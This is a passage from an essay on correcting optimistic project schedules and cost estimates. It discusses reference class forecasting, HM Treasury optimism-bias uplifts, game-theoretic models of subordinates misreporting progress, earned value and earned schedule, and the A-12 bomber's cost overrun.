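| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% | 72 | 97 |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% | 67 | 94 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% | 62 | 84 |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% | 63 | 101 |
| IT systems | 1,318 | 0% | 58% | 60 | 95 |

The typical project was only slightly late, except in rail and to some extent roads. Most of the risk came from a minority that were very late. A principal who corrected an IT project's date by the median delay would leave it unchanged, and would then face a one in five chance of a delay of more than 58%. The Department for Transport's *TAG* workbook gives the underlying curves, so planners can read off the correction for other levels of confidence.

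HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), in force since February 2026, sets the rules for British public spending in general. Officials must increase estimated costs and timescales, and reduce estimated benefits, at the start of an appraisal. They should base the size of the adjustment on their own organisation's past forecast errors and those of similar proposals. An organisation may use the Treasury's generic percentages only if it has no such evidence.

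Those percentages are old. They come from a study by the engineering consultants Mott MacDonald in 2002, and HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still refers officials to the April 2013 guidance for them. For construction time, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives these ranges:

| Type of project | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 2% |
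| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 54% | 10% |

The "upper bound" is misleadingly named, because it is the average overrun that Mott MacDonald found among conventionally procured projects, measured from the outline business case. Many projects will exceed it. Planners start from this figure and reduce it as they deal with the causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital is estimated to take 28 months to build, and adding 39% makes 38.9 months. The planners then choose experienced contractors, investigate the site and take other precautions, which together remove about 24% of the uplift and reduce the forecast to 36.3 months.

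This reduction brings back the planners' optimism, because they themselves claim to have dealt with the risks. HM Treasury therefore wants clear evidence of each precaution and independent verification. The reduction may also count precautions twice, since the projects in the reference class had site surveys and experienced contractors too, and still ran late. Flyvbjerg's rule seems safer. It allows a lower uplift only if the managers have evidence that they estimate significantly better than the managers of those projects did.

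### Tests of accuracy

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) uses data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with the usual alternatives, including simulations of the project plan and earned value management, which extrapolates from the work finished so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

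Oxford Global Projects reviewed other tests and found the same tendency. In a study of 420 building projects in Turkey, reference classes improved cost forecasts and did best in the early stages. The other evidence was thinner, consisting of two studies of offshore wind farms, with nine and ten farms, and one of a single dam. The consultancy also supplied the reference classes it was recommending, but its conclusion was fairly restrained. It said that the method beats others only if the past projects are similar, the class is large enough and the projects are big enough, and that combining it with a detailed estimate of the project at hand gives the best results.

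The British uplifts allow another check, because Oxford Global Projects recalculated the cost overruns with far more projects than Flyvbjerg had in 2004.

| Type of project | Projects in 2004 | Uplift for 50% / 80% confidence | Projects in 2020 | Uplift for 50% / 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% / 32% | 977 | 16% / 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% / 57% | 355 | 19% / 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% / 55% | 117 | 20% / 62% |

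The figures for bridges and tunnels changed little. But if the 2020 figures are right, the old 50% uplift for rail made budgets about 18% too large, and the old 80% uplift for roads made them about 10% too small. This comparison is imperfect because the 2020 database grew out of the earlier one and the two may have measured estimates differently, but it shows how much an official percentage can change when the evidence behind it improves.

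### Objections

A project belongs to many classes, and the forecast can vary so much between them that a promoter who is free to choose the class can largely choose the date. Suppose a British department expects a new IT system to take 24 months. In Oxford Global Projects' worldwide data, the median IT project finished on time, so the forecast stays at 24 months. But the 36 British IT projects in those data had a median delay of 51%, which raises the forecast to about 36 months. For railways, the British record is better than the worldwide one. The 80th-percentile delay was 61% worldwide but 17% among the eight British projects.

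The principal can reduce this freedom by fixing the class before seeing the result, or by testing which classes would have worked in the past. The usual test is *cross-validation*, in which the principal forecasts some finished projects from the others and sees which grouping gives the smallest errors. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar. They identified six properties and used cross-validation to assess the resulting forecasts on 52 real projects. A principal still needs judgement to choose a class, but can check that judgement against finished projects.

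Close matches may also be scarce. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 past projects enough for useful conclusions and says that any data are better than none. The margin of error is still wide at that size. If 20 of 25 past projects stayed within a given delay, the share of future projects that will do so could easily be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Shrinkage helps here too, since it can move the worldwide figure towards that of the eight British railways without replacing it. Flyvbjerg adds that most projects new to an organisation use technology familiar elsewhere, so a city building its first tram line can use the records of other cities.

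People may also use up whatever allowance they get. The students in the planning-fallacy experiments tended to work to their deadlines, so a more generous date could well have led them to finish later. Flyvbjerg acknowledges this risk with budgets and recommends tight contracts and continued cost control. To avoid it, officials following the Treasury's *The Green Book* use the allowance to estimate how much money the government may need, but typically don't give it to the people doing the work.

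A principal can treat time the same way, by letting the contractor work to 8 weeks while booking the removal firm for week 15. The principal has to keep the two dates separate to avoid repeating Crossrail Ltd's mistake of treating a target as a forecast. A correction is also hard to keep secret for long, and subordinates who know about it may change what they report.

The managers of unusual projects often argue that no past project resembles theirs. HS2's planners didn't use a percentage uplift. They made their own risk assessment from detailed risk registers and cost data, according to the Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*. HS2 is now due to open at least ten years late. The standard uplifts might not have been enough either, since a 61% uplift adds ten years only to a project planned to take more than 16. Flyvbjerg concedes that past projects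 may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any of them.

A manager's claim that a building is unusual is a reason to move the reported date later rather than to skip the correction. HM Treasury starts with an uplift of 39% for non-standard buildings, meaning those that are innovative, mostly unique, or complex and difficult to construct, compared with 4% for standard ones.

### What correction cannot add

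These methods remove bias, but they don't improve discrimination between longer and shorter jobs, because they add no information about the particular job. If the contractor with ten past jobs reports 8 weeks left on each of two sites, both reports become 12 weeks, even if one site needs 8 and the other 20. Reports of 4, 6 and 8 weeks become 6, 9 and 12, so their order doesn't change.

The students' school assignments took about 1.8 times as long as forecast, so multiplying every forecast by 1.8 would have removed nearly all the bias. The correlation between forecast and actual days would have stayed at 0.36, because multiplying by a constant cannot change it. The corrected forecasts would therefore still have been a poor guide to which students would take longest.

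Correcting different contractors' reports by different amounts can change which job the principal expects to finish first. If one contractor's typical ratio is 1.2 and another's is 2, a report of 10 weeks from the first becomes 12, and a report of 7 weeks from the second becomes 14. The new order is based on what the principal knows about the contractors and adds no information about either site.

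The same problem arises when choosing between proposals. Adding 57% to each of five competing railway bids leaves the lowest bid the lowest, and the principal needs evidence from outside the bid to tell whether that railway would really cost less or the estimate is just optimistic. The uplift does partly allow for low estimates being more likely to win, because the projects in a reference class all won approval, often with the help of an estimate that happened to be too low.

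## What happens when subordinates expect to be discounted

A superior who expects a distorted report often corrects for it informally, by believing good news a little less or cutting a request for time. Downs called this *counterbiasing* in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). The superior recovers the truth by guessing the size of the distortion correctly. But subordinates who expect a correction allow for it when they write the report.

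### Padding and cutting

Suppose a manager thinks staff ask for more time than they need, and cuts every estimate by 20%. Staff who need 10 weeks learn to ask for 12.5, because 80% of 12.5 is 10. The manager then sees that jobs estimated at 12.5 weeks take 10, and concludes the cut is right. The cut does no harm as long as everyone knows about it. But a newcomer who honestly asks for 10 weeks gets 8 and finishes two weeks late, and the manager may well decide that the newcomer is the worst estimator in the team.

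Staff could get the same 10 weeks by asking for 15 if the manager cut every estimate by a third. The size of the padding and the cut doesn't matter, provided they cancel out and both sides have the same figures in mind.

Staff's padding and the manager's cut stop cancelling out if staff want some slack. Suppose staff try to get 11 weeks for a 10-week job, and the manager finds out each time that the job took only 10. With a 20% cut, they ask for 13.75 weeks. The manager then raises the cut to 27%, so next time they ask for 15.1, and then 16.6. The requests grow by 10% a round and reach almost 36 weeks ten rounds after the first. If staff spend the extra week instead of finishing early, they waste a week on every job, but the requests stop growing because a job estimated at 13.75 weeks now takes 11 and a 20% cut still looks right.

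Subordinates who want to look fast can respond to a correction by promising even earlier dates. Progress reports usually understate the time left, so the models below describe a subordinate who wants it to look short.

### When misreporting costs nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a report can convey when the sender knows the truth but wants the recipient to act as though it were different. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

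In the standard example, *x* is the time left on a job, as a share of the longest it could be, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The principal chooses a plan *a* and loses (*a* − *x*)², so the best plan for the principal is *x*. The subordinate loses (*a* − *x* + *b*)², so the best plan for the subordinate is *x* − *b*. Both of them know *b*, the gap between what they want. (This is not the slope *b* used earlier to correct estimates.) If a job has up to 20 weeks left and *b* is 0.05, the subordinate wants the principal to plan on one week less than the time actually left.

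An exact time estimate can't stay reliable. If the principal believed it, the subordinate would subtract a week from it. If the principal added the week back, the subordinate would subtract two, and so on without end. A coarser report can stay reliable, because the only lie available may mislead the principal more than the subordinate wants.

Suppose *c* is the boundary between two messages. A subordinate with exactly *c* left must be indifferent between them, so the two resulting plans must be equally far from *c* − *b*. Each plan is the midpoint of its interval. If the interval below the boundary has width *v* and the one above it has width *w*, the midpoints are *c* − *v*/2 and *c* + *w*/2. Their average is *c* + (*w* − *v*)/4, and setting that equal to *c* − *b* gives

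*v* = *w* + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* wider than the next one up. If there are *N* intervals and the top one has width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* has to be positive, *N* distinct messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.05 the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three survive. Their widths, from the low end, are about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. On the 20-week job they look like this:

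| Message | Weeks really left | Principal plans on |
|---|---|---|
| "Nearly done" | 0 to 10.7 | 5.3 |
| "Some way to go" | 10.7 to 17.3 | 14.0 |
| "Badly behind" | 17.3 to 20 | 18.7 |

"Nearly done" is the vaguest message and covers more than half of all cases. If it covered fewer, subordinates just outside its range would use it too. For example, a subordinate with 12 weeks left wants the principal to plan on 11. Saying "nearly done" would lead the principal to plan on 5.3 weeks, while an honest report leads to a plan of 14. Since 14 is closer to 11, the subordinate tells the truth.

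At most three messages can survive, and there may be fewer. If the principal ignores every report, the subordinate has no reason to write informative ones, and the principal is then right to ignore them.

The loss of information is large for such a small disagreement. The table below applies the same example to other gaps on the 20-week job. For each gap, it gives the principal's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) with the most informative messages possible, and the error if the principal lets the subordinate set the date.

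| Gap between what the two want | Most messages possible | Typical error using the messages | Error if the subordinate sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 weeks | 7 | 1.1 weeks | 0.2 weeks |
| 1 week | 3 | 2.5 weeks | 1 week |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 3.5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 1 | 5.8 weeks | 5 weeks |

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) credits this comparison to the economist Wouter Dessein, who showed that in the standard example the principal does better by handing over the decision whenever reports that carry no penalty for lying could convey any information. A principal who accepts a date that is always a week early loses less than one who tries to add the week back and so makes the reports vaguer. But the principal has to let the date stand, because if the subordinate suspects a correction, the two are back to three messages. The principal also has to accept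 any honest mistake in the date, which this example leaves out because the subordinate knows exactly how much time is left.

### When misreporting has a cost

When lying has no direct downside for the sender, the wording of the messages is also arbitrary. The three in the example would work equally well as "red", "blue" and "green", so the model doesn't account for why real reports tend to be too early if taken literally. Kartik gets that result by adding a direct downside to lying. An occasional audit might catch the lie, faking the figures might take effort, and some people dislike lying.

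If *r* is the reported time left, the subordinate now loses

(*a* − *x* + *b*)² + *k*(*x* − *r*)²,

where *k* sets how costly it is to misreport. (This *k* is unrelated to the one used earlier for short records.) Suppose the principal adds a fixed amount to each report, and that this brings the plan exactly to the truth. By taking a further small amount *ε* off the report, the subordinate moves the plan by *ε* in the direction they want, which is worth about 2*bε*. If they have already understated the time by *u*, the extra understatement costs about 2*kuε*. Gain and cost balance when

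*u* = *b*/*k*.

With a gap of one week and *k* = 1, a subordinate with 10 weeks left reports 9, and the principal adds a week and plans on 10. The subordinate bears the burden of a lie that fooled nobody, but can't do better by reporting honestly, because the principal would read 10 as 11. The honest newcomer who asked for 10 weeks and got 8 has the same problem.

This would explain how one contractor's dates can be wrong for years and still be useful. The correction here is a fixed number of weeks, but multiplying by a ratio would suit a subordinate whose wish to mislead grows with the length of the job.

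The decoding fails when a job is almost finished, because nobody can report less than zero weeks left. With *k* = 1, everyone with less than about 1.4 weeks to go reports zero, and the principal has to assume the middle of that range. The understatement is zero for a 20-week job and close to a week for an 18-week one. The principal's typical error is 0.1 weeks, compared with 2.5 when there was no penalty for lying. If *k* falls to 0.25, subordinates understate the time by nearly four weeks, and everyone with less than about four weeks to go claims to have finished, but the typical error is still only about half a week. As *k* approaches zero, that group grows until exact decoding is impossible and the reports convey no more than they would with no penalty for lying.

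A penalty for lying also reverses the advice about handing over the decision. In this example, Kartik's calculations show that once *k* is at least 0.25, a principal does better by reading and correcting the report than by letting the subordinate decide, however far apart their wishes are.

Kartik cites experiments in which people revealed more of the truth than would be expected if lying had no downside for them, and studies of stock analysts who gave inflated recommendations for companies their firms did business with. The analysts had a reason to exaggerate, but their pay and reputations also depended on being right, so they fit the model fairly well. None of this evidence is about completion dates.

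#### Gullible principals and vague reports

A subordinate may also limit the understatement because the principal might take the report literally. If the subordinate thinks the chance of that is *q*, the effect is like a lying cost with *k* = *q*/(1 − *q*), so an even chance gives *k* = 1. A literal-minded principal would plan on the reported date, so the subordinate's best report to that principal is one week earlier than the true date. The possibility of a more suspicious principal makes the subordinate take off another week, for a total of two. The subordinate goes no further because a literal-minded principal would plan on even an unrealistically early date.

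Subordinates can also be vague. Kartik extends the model to statements such as "between two and six weeks", which carry no penalty if the truth is somewhere in the range. If the subordinate always wants to look as close to finishing as possible, the principal can respond to any range as if the subordinate had claimed its worst end. "Two to six weeks" then gets the same response as "six weeks", so being vague doesn't help the subordinate. But the subordinate in this model knows the exact answer. Real subordinates may give a range because they are uncertain, and if the principal always assumes the worst end, they will soon stop reporting their uncertainty.

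### Where a steady discount breaks down

Discounting becomes stable if misreporting hurts the subordinate, the principal knows roughly how much the subordinate wants to mislead, and the two deal with each other often enough for the principal to learn the right correction. If misreporting doesn't hurt the subordinate, reports can convey only a few coarse messages, even when the principal knows the bias. If it does but the principal doesn't know the size of the bias, reports remain informative, but the principal corrects some too much and others too little. Repeated dealings help with both problems because past outcomes reveal the bias and a subordinate with a reputation to keep has more to lose by exaggerating.

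#### When the stakes change

A contractor may slant a routine update slightly, and slant an update much more when the next contract depends on it. If the principal can tell which reports matter to the contractor, correcting the two kinds separately will work. If not, a single correction for both will leave errors that don't average out on any one job.

Suppose the gap is one week on the half of a subordinate's jobs where little is at stake and four weeks on the half where a lot is, and the principal can't tell which jobs are which. With *k* = 1, the principal adds the average of 2.5 weeks to every report. The subordinate then does best to understate by the midpoint of that expected correction and the job's gap, which is 1.75 weeks on low-stakes jobs and 3.25 weeks on high-stakes ones. Every corrected date is therefore 0.75 weeks too late or too early.

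The errors can also put jobs in the wrong order. A routine job with 10 weeks left is reported as 8.25, and a high-stakes job with 11 weeks left as 7.75. The principal will expect the longer job to finish first, and applying the same correction to both reports cannot fix the order.

#### When someone is replaced

The correction is specific to one principal and one subordinate. A principal who is used to adding a week will plan for a date a week too late when a new subordinate reports honestly, and a new principal who takes the old subordinate literally will plan for a date a week too early. Shrinkage limits the damage, but with the figures used earlier, a newcomer's own record gets half the weight only after four finished jobs. If each job takes a year, many people will have moved on by then.

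Reports from subordinates who are about to leave may be even harder to interpret, because a damaged reputation harms them less. Suppose *k* falls to zero for someone whose principal still adds one week. With 10 weeks left, the subordinate reports 8 and the principal plans on 9, as the subordinate wanted. The principal can't foresee this from past reports, because the subordinate made them when their reputation still mattered to them.

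#### When every layer corrects the last

Successive corrections can make an estimate much too long, just as small cuts by successive managers made the 20-week job reach the principal as 13. Suppose a team leader expects a job to take 20 weeks and reports 16. The manager above knows that this team's estimates run 20% short, and restores the figure to 20. If the next two managers have also heard this and each make the same correction, the estimate rises to 25 weeks and then 31.

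Padding can build up in the same way. Three layers that each add 25% to offset an expected 20% cut will turn a 10-week request into 19.5 weeks. If only the person at the top makes the cut, the team gets 15.6 weeks.

Each of these managers would be right if nobody else had adjusted the figure. The simplest protection is to pass the original estimate all the way up, with each manager's correction written beside it. That doesn't help if the original estimate was vague, because a manager who has heard only "nearly done" has nothing more precise to pass on.

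### Should a principal promise to investigate?

*Value of Middle Managers* (Honryo and Miura, 2023) presents a model in which checking the work every time, as a principal who can't interpret a report might do, is never the best policy. This holds even if checking takes little effort and the middle manager is very biased.

In their model, an employee wants the boss to approve a new project. The project's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the boss wants to approve it only if it is better than the existing arrangement, whose quality *s* is known. The employee knows the project's quality and prepares evidence, which takes less effort for a good project than for a bad one. A middle manager sees the evidence without giving anything up and tells the boss either "approve" or "reject". The boss can act on that advice or give up *d* to look at the evidence. The manager may like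 new projects more than the boss does, and loses something if the boss looks.

Suppose *s* = 0.6, *d* = 0.02, and the manager is strongly in favour of new projects. These are the boss's average results:

| What the boss does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Decides without any information | 0.600 |
| Always looks at the evidence | 0.660 |
| Looks only after "approve", and only some of the time | 0.669 |
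| Learns the quality for free (impossible here) | 0.680 |

A boss who checks every endorsement never makes a mistake but pays for every check. If the boss checks only some, he or she will approve a few projects with quality between 0.45 and 0.6, but will lose less on them than the skipped checks would have cost.

The boss can trust "reject" without investigating because it goes against what the manager wants. The manager will say it about the worst projects because endorsing them might prompt an investigation, which would expose them anyway and also leave the manager worse off. When the manager is this biased, the advice is useful only because the boss might check it, so Honryo and Miura call advice and investigation complements. When the bias is small, they are substitutes, because the boss can learn most of what matters from the advice alone.

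For progress reports, this suggests checking some of the good news and accepting the bad. If a manager who likes to look fast admits to a delay, a site visit to confirm it is probably a waste of money. This applies only if the manager is known to overstate progress. If someone exaggerates difficulties to get an easier assignment, their bad news needs checking.

The model covers only the approval of projects, so it can't be used to decide how often to inspect one that is under way. The boss in the model doesn't commit to a rate of checking, and checks some endorsements because checking and not checking are equally good at that point. Honryo and Miura compare this boss with one who always checks, so their result is not an argument against announcing in advance that you will check, say, one report in five.

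They also find that a slightly sceptical manager can be better than a slightly enthusiastic one. With *s* = 0.6, a manager who undervalues new projects by up to 0.2 lets the boss decide as well as if she had seen the quality herself, without any investigation. The employee has to produce stronger evidence to persuade such a manager, and only good projects are worth the effort. An enthusiastic manager accepts weaker evidence, so the employee supplies less of it. This is a reason to put someone slightly cautious between an eager contractor and the principal.

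Honryo and Miura support their argument with data on British private firms between 1980 and 2004. About 20% of the firms heard from employees both directly and through unions, and those firms used more of the personnel practices that researchers associate with good performance than firms with only one channel or neither. This support is weak, since a union isn't a middle manager and better-managed firms may be more likely to set up both channels.

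Downs thought that channels that bypass intermediate managers look inefficient but are necessary, because without them people at the top can't tell how much the official reports distort. Such channels may also affect whom managers hire. Friebel and Raith (2001), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, model a manager who hires a worker, who can then tell the principal that she is better at the job than the manager is. The easier it is for her to reach the principal, the more reason a weak manager has to hire someone who poses no threat. Depending on the costs, the best policy may be to leave the channel fully open, restrict it or close it. A principal who bypasses a manager to get honest dates may therefore end up with a weaker team, although the risk is smaller if the manager doesn't choose the team.

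## Measuring finished work instead of asking for a date

A principal can avoid some of this guesswork by asking what the subordinate has finished, which someone can check, and working out the date from the answer. But the principal has to ask about specific pieces of work, because subordinates tend to answer general questions about progress with a percentage, which can be badly misleading.

### Why a job stays 90% complete

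Suppose a programmer expects a job to take 20 weeks, but it will really take 40. With no better measure, the programmer reports progress by dividing the weeks worked by 20. The report is 50% at week 10 and 90% at week 18, when the job is really 45% done. After that the reported figure can rise only slowly, so it stays between 90% and 100% for the remaining 22 weeks, more than half the length of the job.

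In *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, Abdel-Hamid (1988) studied this pattern with a computer simulation of a NASA software project. He traced it to a combination of underestimating the work and poor visibility of progress. In the example, either factor alone would do less harm. A programmer who had estimated 40 weeks would have reported the right percentages even without being able to see progress. One who could see at week 18 that less than half the program existed would have noticed that the estimate was wrong.

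Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, recommended in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that milestones be defined so sharply that a team has plainly either met them or not. "The program passes all 40 acceptance tests" is sharp enough, but "coding mostly finished" is not. Brooks thought that people rarely lie about a milestone so sharp that they can't deceive themselves about it.

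A single milestone at the end of a job would be unambiguous, but the principal would learn nothing until then. The job has to be split into pieces small enough that the principal gets regular updates.

### Earned value

Suppose a contractor agrees to resurface 20 stretches of road in 20 months, one a month, for £100 million, or £5 million each. After ten months the contractor has finished eight stretches and spent £60 million. *Earned value management* compares three figures:

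- *planned value*, the budget for all the work due by now, which is £50 million;
- *earned value*, the budget for the work actually finished, which is £40 million;
- *actual cost*, which is £60 million.

Earned value shows that the contractor is not ahead, because the £60 million it has spent has produced only £40 million worth of work. A principal who compared only spending with the plan would see an extra £10 million, which could mean that the contractor was ahead.

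*Cost efficiency* (officially the "cost performance index") is earned value divided by actual cost, which here is 40/60, or 0.67. If the contractor does the rest of the job at the same efficiency, the whole job will cost £100 million/0.67, or about £150 million.

Now suppose the contractor still promises to finish for £110 million. The principal can calculate the efficiency this requires by dividing the work left by the money left:

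(100 − 40) / (110 − 60) = 60/50 = 1.2.

The contractor has so far got 67p of work out of each pound spent, and would have to get £1.20 of work out of each pound from now on. There may be a good explanation, such as early spending on a machine that will speed up the later stretches. But the principal now knows what to ask about, without knowing anything about roads.

An even quicker version of this test compares the current overrun with the forecast final overrun. The contractor has overrun by £20 million so far and forecasts a final overrun of £10 million, so the remaining work would have to cost £10 million less than budgeted.

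### From finished work to a date

The usual schedule index, earned value divided by planned value, ends at 1 for every finished project, however late. In the example it is 40/50, or 0.8, partway through the project. Planned value stops rising at £100 million in month 20, but earned value keeps rising until it also reaches £100 million. Christensen notes in *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* that the two are equal at the end of a contract.

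*Earned schedule* avoids this by measuring progress in months instead of money. The measure is the month by which the plan called for the amount of work now finished. The plan called for eight stretches by month 8, so the contractor has done 8 months' work in 10, a pace of 0.8. At that pace, the job planned for 20 months will take 20/0.8, or 25 months. The table shows what happens if the pace never changes.

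| Month | Planned value (£m) | Earned value (£m) | Usual schedule index | Months' work done | Pace by earned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 22.5 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 18 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.80 |

The usual index starts to improve in month 20, just as the contractor misses the deadline.

The required-efficiency test also works for dates. If the contractor promises at month 10 to finish by month 22, it has 12 months to do the remaining 12 months of planned work. That would require a pace of 1, and its pace so far has been 0.8. Finishing by the original date, month 20, would require a pace of 1.2.

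This is a useful check on a completion date that never moves. In its 2026 assessment of 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes, GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, found that several had not set new delivery dates or were delaying critical interim milestones. According to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), GAO thought the static delivery dates raised questions about these programmes. Suppose the contractor in the road example moves the tenth stretch from month 10 to month 12.5 and leaves the end date alone. The last ten stretches then have to be finished in 7.5 months, a pace of 1.33, so the unchanged end date now commits the contractor to working a third faster than originally planned.

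### How well past efficiency predicts the rest

The projection of £150 million assumes that the contractor will be as inefficient on the remaining stretches as on the first eight. In *Cost Performance Index Stability*, Christensen and Heise tested how much cost efficiency changes during a job, using 155 US defence contracts from 44 programmes. They called it stable if its highest and lowest values were less than 0.2 apart. It was stable from the halfway point onwards in 153 contracts, and from 20% completion onwards in 134. When efficiency changed, it usually fell, so they treat the projected cost as a minimum.

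The road contractor's promise looks doubtful by this standard. Finishing for £110 million would require a final efficiency of 100/110, or 0.91, which is 0.24 higher than the current efficiency.

However, as Christensen and Heise acknowledge, the figure is stable largely because it covers everything since the start of the contract. Suppose the road contractor does all the remaining work on budget. Efficiency on the new work rises from 0.67 to 1, but efficiency over the whole job rises only to 0.83. That would count as stable, even though the job would cost £120 million instead of £150 million. When Christensen and Heise measured efficiency three months at a time, it was stable after the halfway point in only 10 of the 155 contracts.

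Christensen examined 64 completed defence contracts to see whether contractors recover from cost overruns. On average, the final overrun was larger than the overrun at earlier stages. This result was clearest between 10% and 70% complete, and it generally held whatever the type of weapon or contract. Two Pentagon analysts, Wayne Abba and Gary Christle, had reached the same conclusion from a more casual review of over 500 contracts. They also thought that managers could reverse an overrun by acting on the figures early, but seldom did.

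Later studies are less encouraging about early projections. Clayson, Thal and White (2018), in *Cost performance index stability*, found that the cost efficiency of environmental clean-up projects did not settle until 41% of the way through their duration. *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion*, an article in the Defense Acquisition Research Journal, found that projections for development programmes lasting five years or more did not settle within 10% of the final cost until the programmes were about 70% complete, which is late for a decision to cancel. Comparing projections with the final cost is a harder test than Christensen and Heise's, since a projection can be stable and still be wrong.

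In the first half of a long job, the projection seems accurate enough to challenge an optimistic promise but not to set a budget. A principal could instead base the budget on a reference class of similar past jobs. Most of this evidence concerns cost, so it is little help in judging how well earned schedule predicts dates.

### The A-12

In January 1988 the US Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contractors would pay any costs above a ceiling price of $4.777 billion, and the first flight was due in June 1990. The contractors had sound earned value systems and recorded their progress in them.

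The Pentagon office that normally checked such records had no access to these because the aircraft was secret. Abba (2026) recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that his office got access on 26 March 1990, during a review of four major aircraft programmes. That day, an analyst told Christle, who ran the office, that the contract was a disaster. Christle checked the figures and reported that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. The office also estimated that the programme was at least a year behind schedule. The Navy and the contractors were still forecasting a first flight by early 1991 and a cost below the ceiling.

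The contractors' own figures for April made that forecast hard to believe. According to Christensen, the work was 37% complete and cost efficiency was 0.77. The contractors had overrun by $459 million but forecast a final overrun of $354 million, so they would have had to recover $105 million on the remaining work. The figures imply a budget of about $4.2 billion. To meet their forecast, the contractors needed an efficiency of about 1.04 on the remaining work. At 0.77, the total cost would have been about $5.4 billion.

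John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard Christle's estimate on 4 April and telephoned the two companies nine days later. General Dynamics said costs might exceed the ceiling by $100–300 million, which the companies could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas said they would not exceed it. Betti considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" when it came to the A-12. He told the Secretary of Defense that the programme had a cost risk and a tight schedule, but no specific problem. On 26 April the Secretary announced that the A-12 would continue and would fly in early 1991.

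On 31 May the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day the contractors admitted that the first flight would be delayed, that costs would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications. The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991.

Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led an inquiry into why the April briefings had been so wrong. His November 1990 report concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had operated them properly. *How the A-12 Went Down*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Beach also blamed the contractors, who had noticed the growing gaps between plan and performance but had not alerted the Navy promptly. Abba adds that the analysts had read the trends correctly but no manager relied on their reports, and that one admiral suppressed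 bad cost figures to avoid distracting a senior official from approving the next stage.

The Inspector General criticised Betti for accepting general assurances without making the Navy and the contractors show what was wrong with the $1 billion estimate, but Beach's team thought he had acted appropriately. Abba agreed with Beach's team, though he admired Betti and worked for Christle, so he is hardly neutral. Still, it seems hard to expect an official to side with one newly arrived analyst against a whole programme without a rule about whose figure to believe.

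The Pentagon adopted such a rule soon after the cancellation. According to Christensen, once a contract is at least 15% complete, a programme manager has to justify any estimate of the final cost that is lower than the projection from cost efficiency. Beach had criticised the A-12's manager for treating that projection as the most the aircraft could cost, when it was closer to the least.

Optimistic forecasts of this kind still occur. GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2024) found that the shipbuilder's cost estimate for the first of a new class of American submarines assumed a large future improvement that GAO thought unrealistic. By September 2025 the estimate reflected past performance. GAO also wanted the shipbuilder's earned value reports to explain the causes of missed targets, but in March 2026 Navy officials said they would not ask for this because they already discussed the causes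 at monthly briefings. Briefings leave less of a record for anyone who later wants to check, as Christle did, whether the assurances match the figures, though they may well be enough for the people who attend.

### How subordinates can game the count

The figures come from the subordinate, who can make progress look better by choosing which work to do first, how to count unfinished work, or when to replace the plan.

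#### Doing the easy work first

Suppose ten of the road stretches are in open country and cost £4 million each, while the other ten run through towns and cost £11 million each. The budget still allows £5 million for every stretch. If the contractor does eight country stretches first, earned value is £40 million and actual cost is £32 million. Cost efficiency is then 1.25, and the projected total is £80 million, although the job will cost £150 million.

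The best protection is to give each task a budget that matches its difficulty before work starts, preferably based on an estimate from someone other than the contractor. The contractor then gains nothing by choosing the easy tasks. The principal can also check which tasks are finished, not just how many. For example, the plan may have called for five country stretches and five town stretches by month 10, while the contractor has finished only the five country ones. There may be an innocent reason, such as a late permit, but the principal can't rely on the projection until the contractor has finished a few town stretches.

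#### Claiming too much for unfinished work

Counting work that is under way can make the measure depend on percentage estimates again. Suppose the contractor has finished eight stretches and half-finished another four, but claims that those four are 90% complete. The claim raises earned value by £18 million, from £40 million to £58 million. The job now appears to be ahead of schedule, with a cost efficiency of 0.97.

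The strictest safeguard is to give no credit until a task is finished. This is too harsh here, because it ignores £10 million of real work on the four half-finished stretches. Smaller tasks reduce the error, since less of the job is in progress at any time. Some principals instead give half the credit when a task starts and half when it ends, but a contractor can exploit that by starting everything at once, and breaking ground on all 12 remaining stretches would earn £30 million of credit.

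Materials need a similar rule, or a contractor could show progress just by placing orders. Under the American criteria in PPPL's *Earned Value Management System Criteria*, a contractor can take no credit for materials before it receives them or makes progress payments on them.

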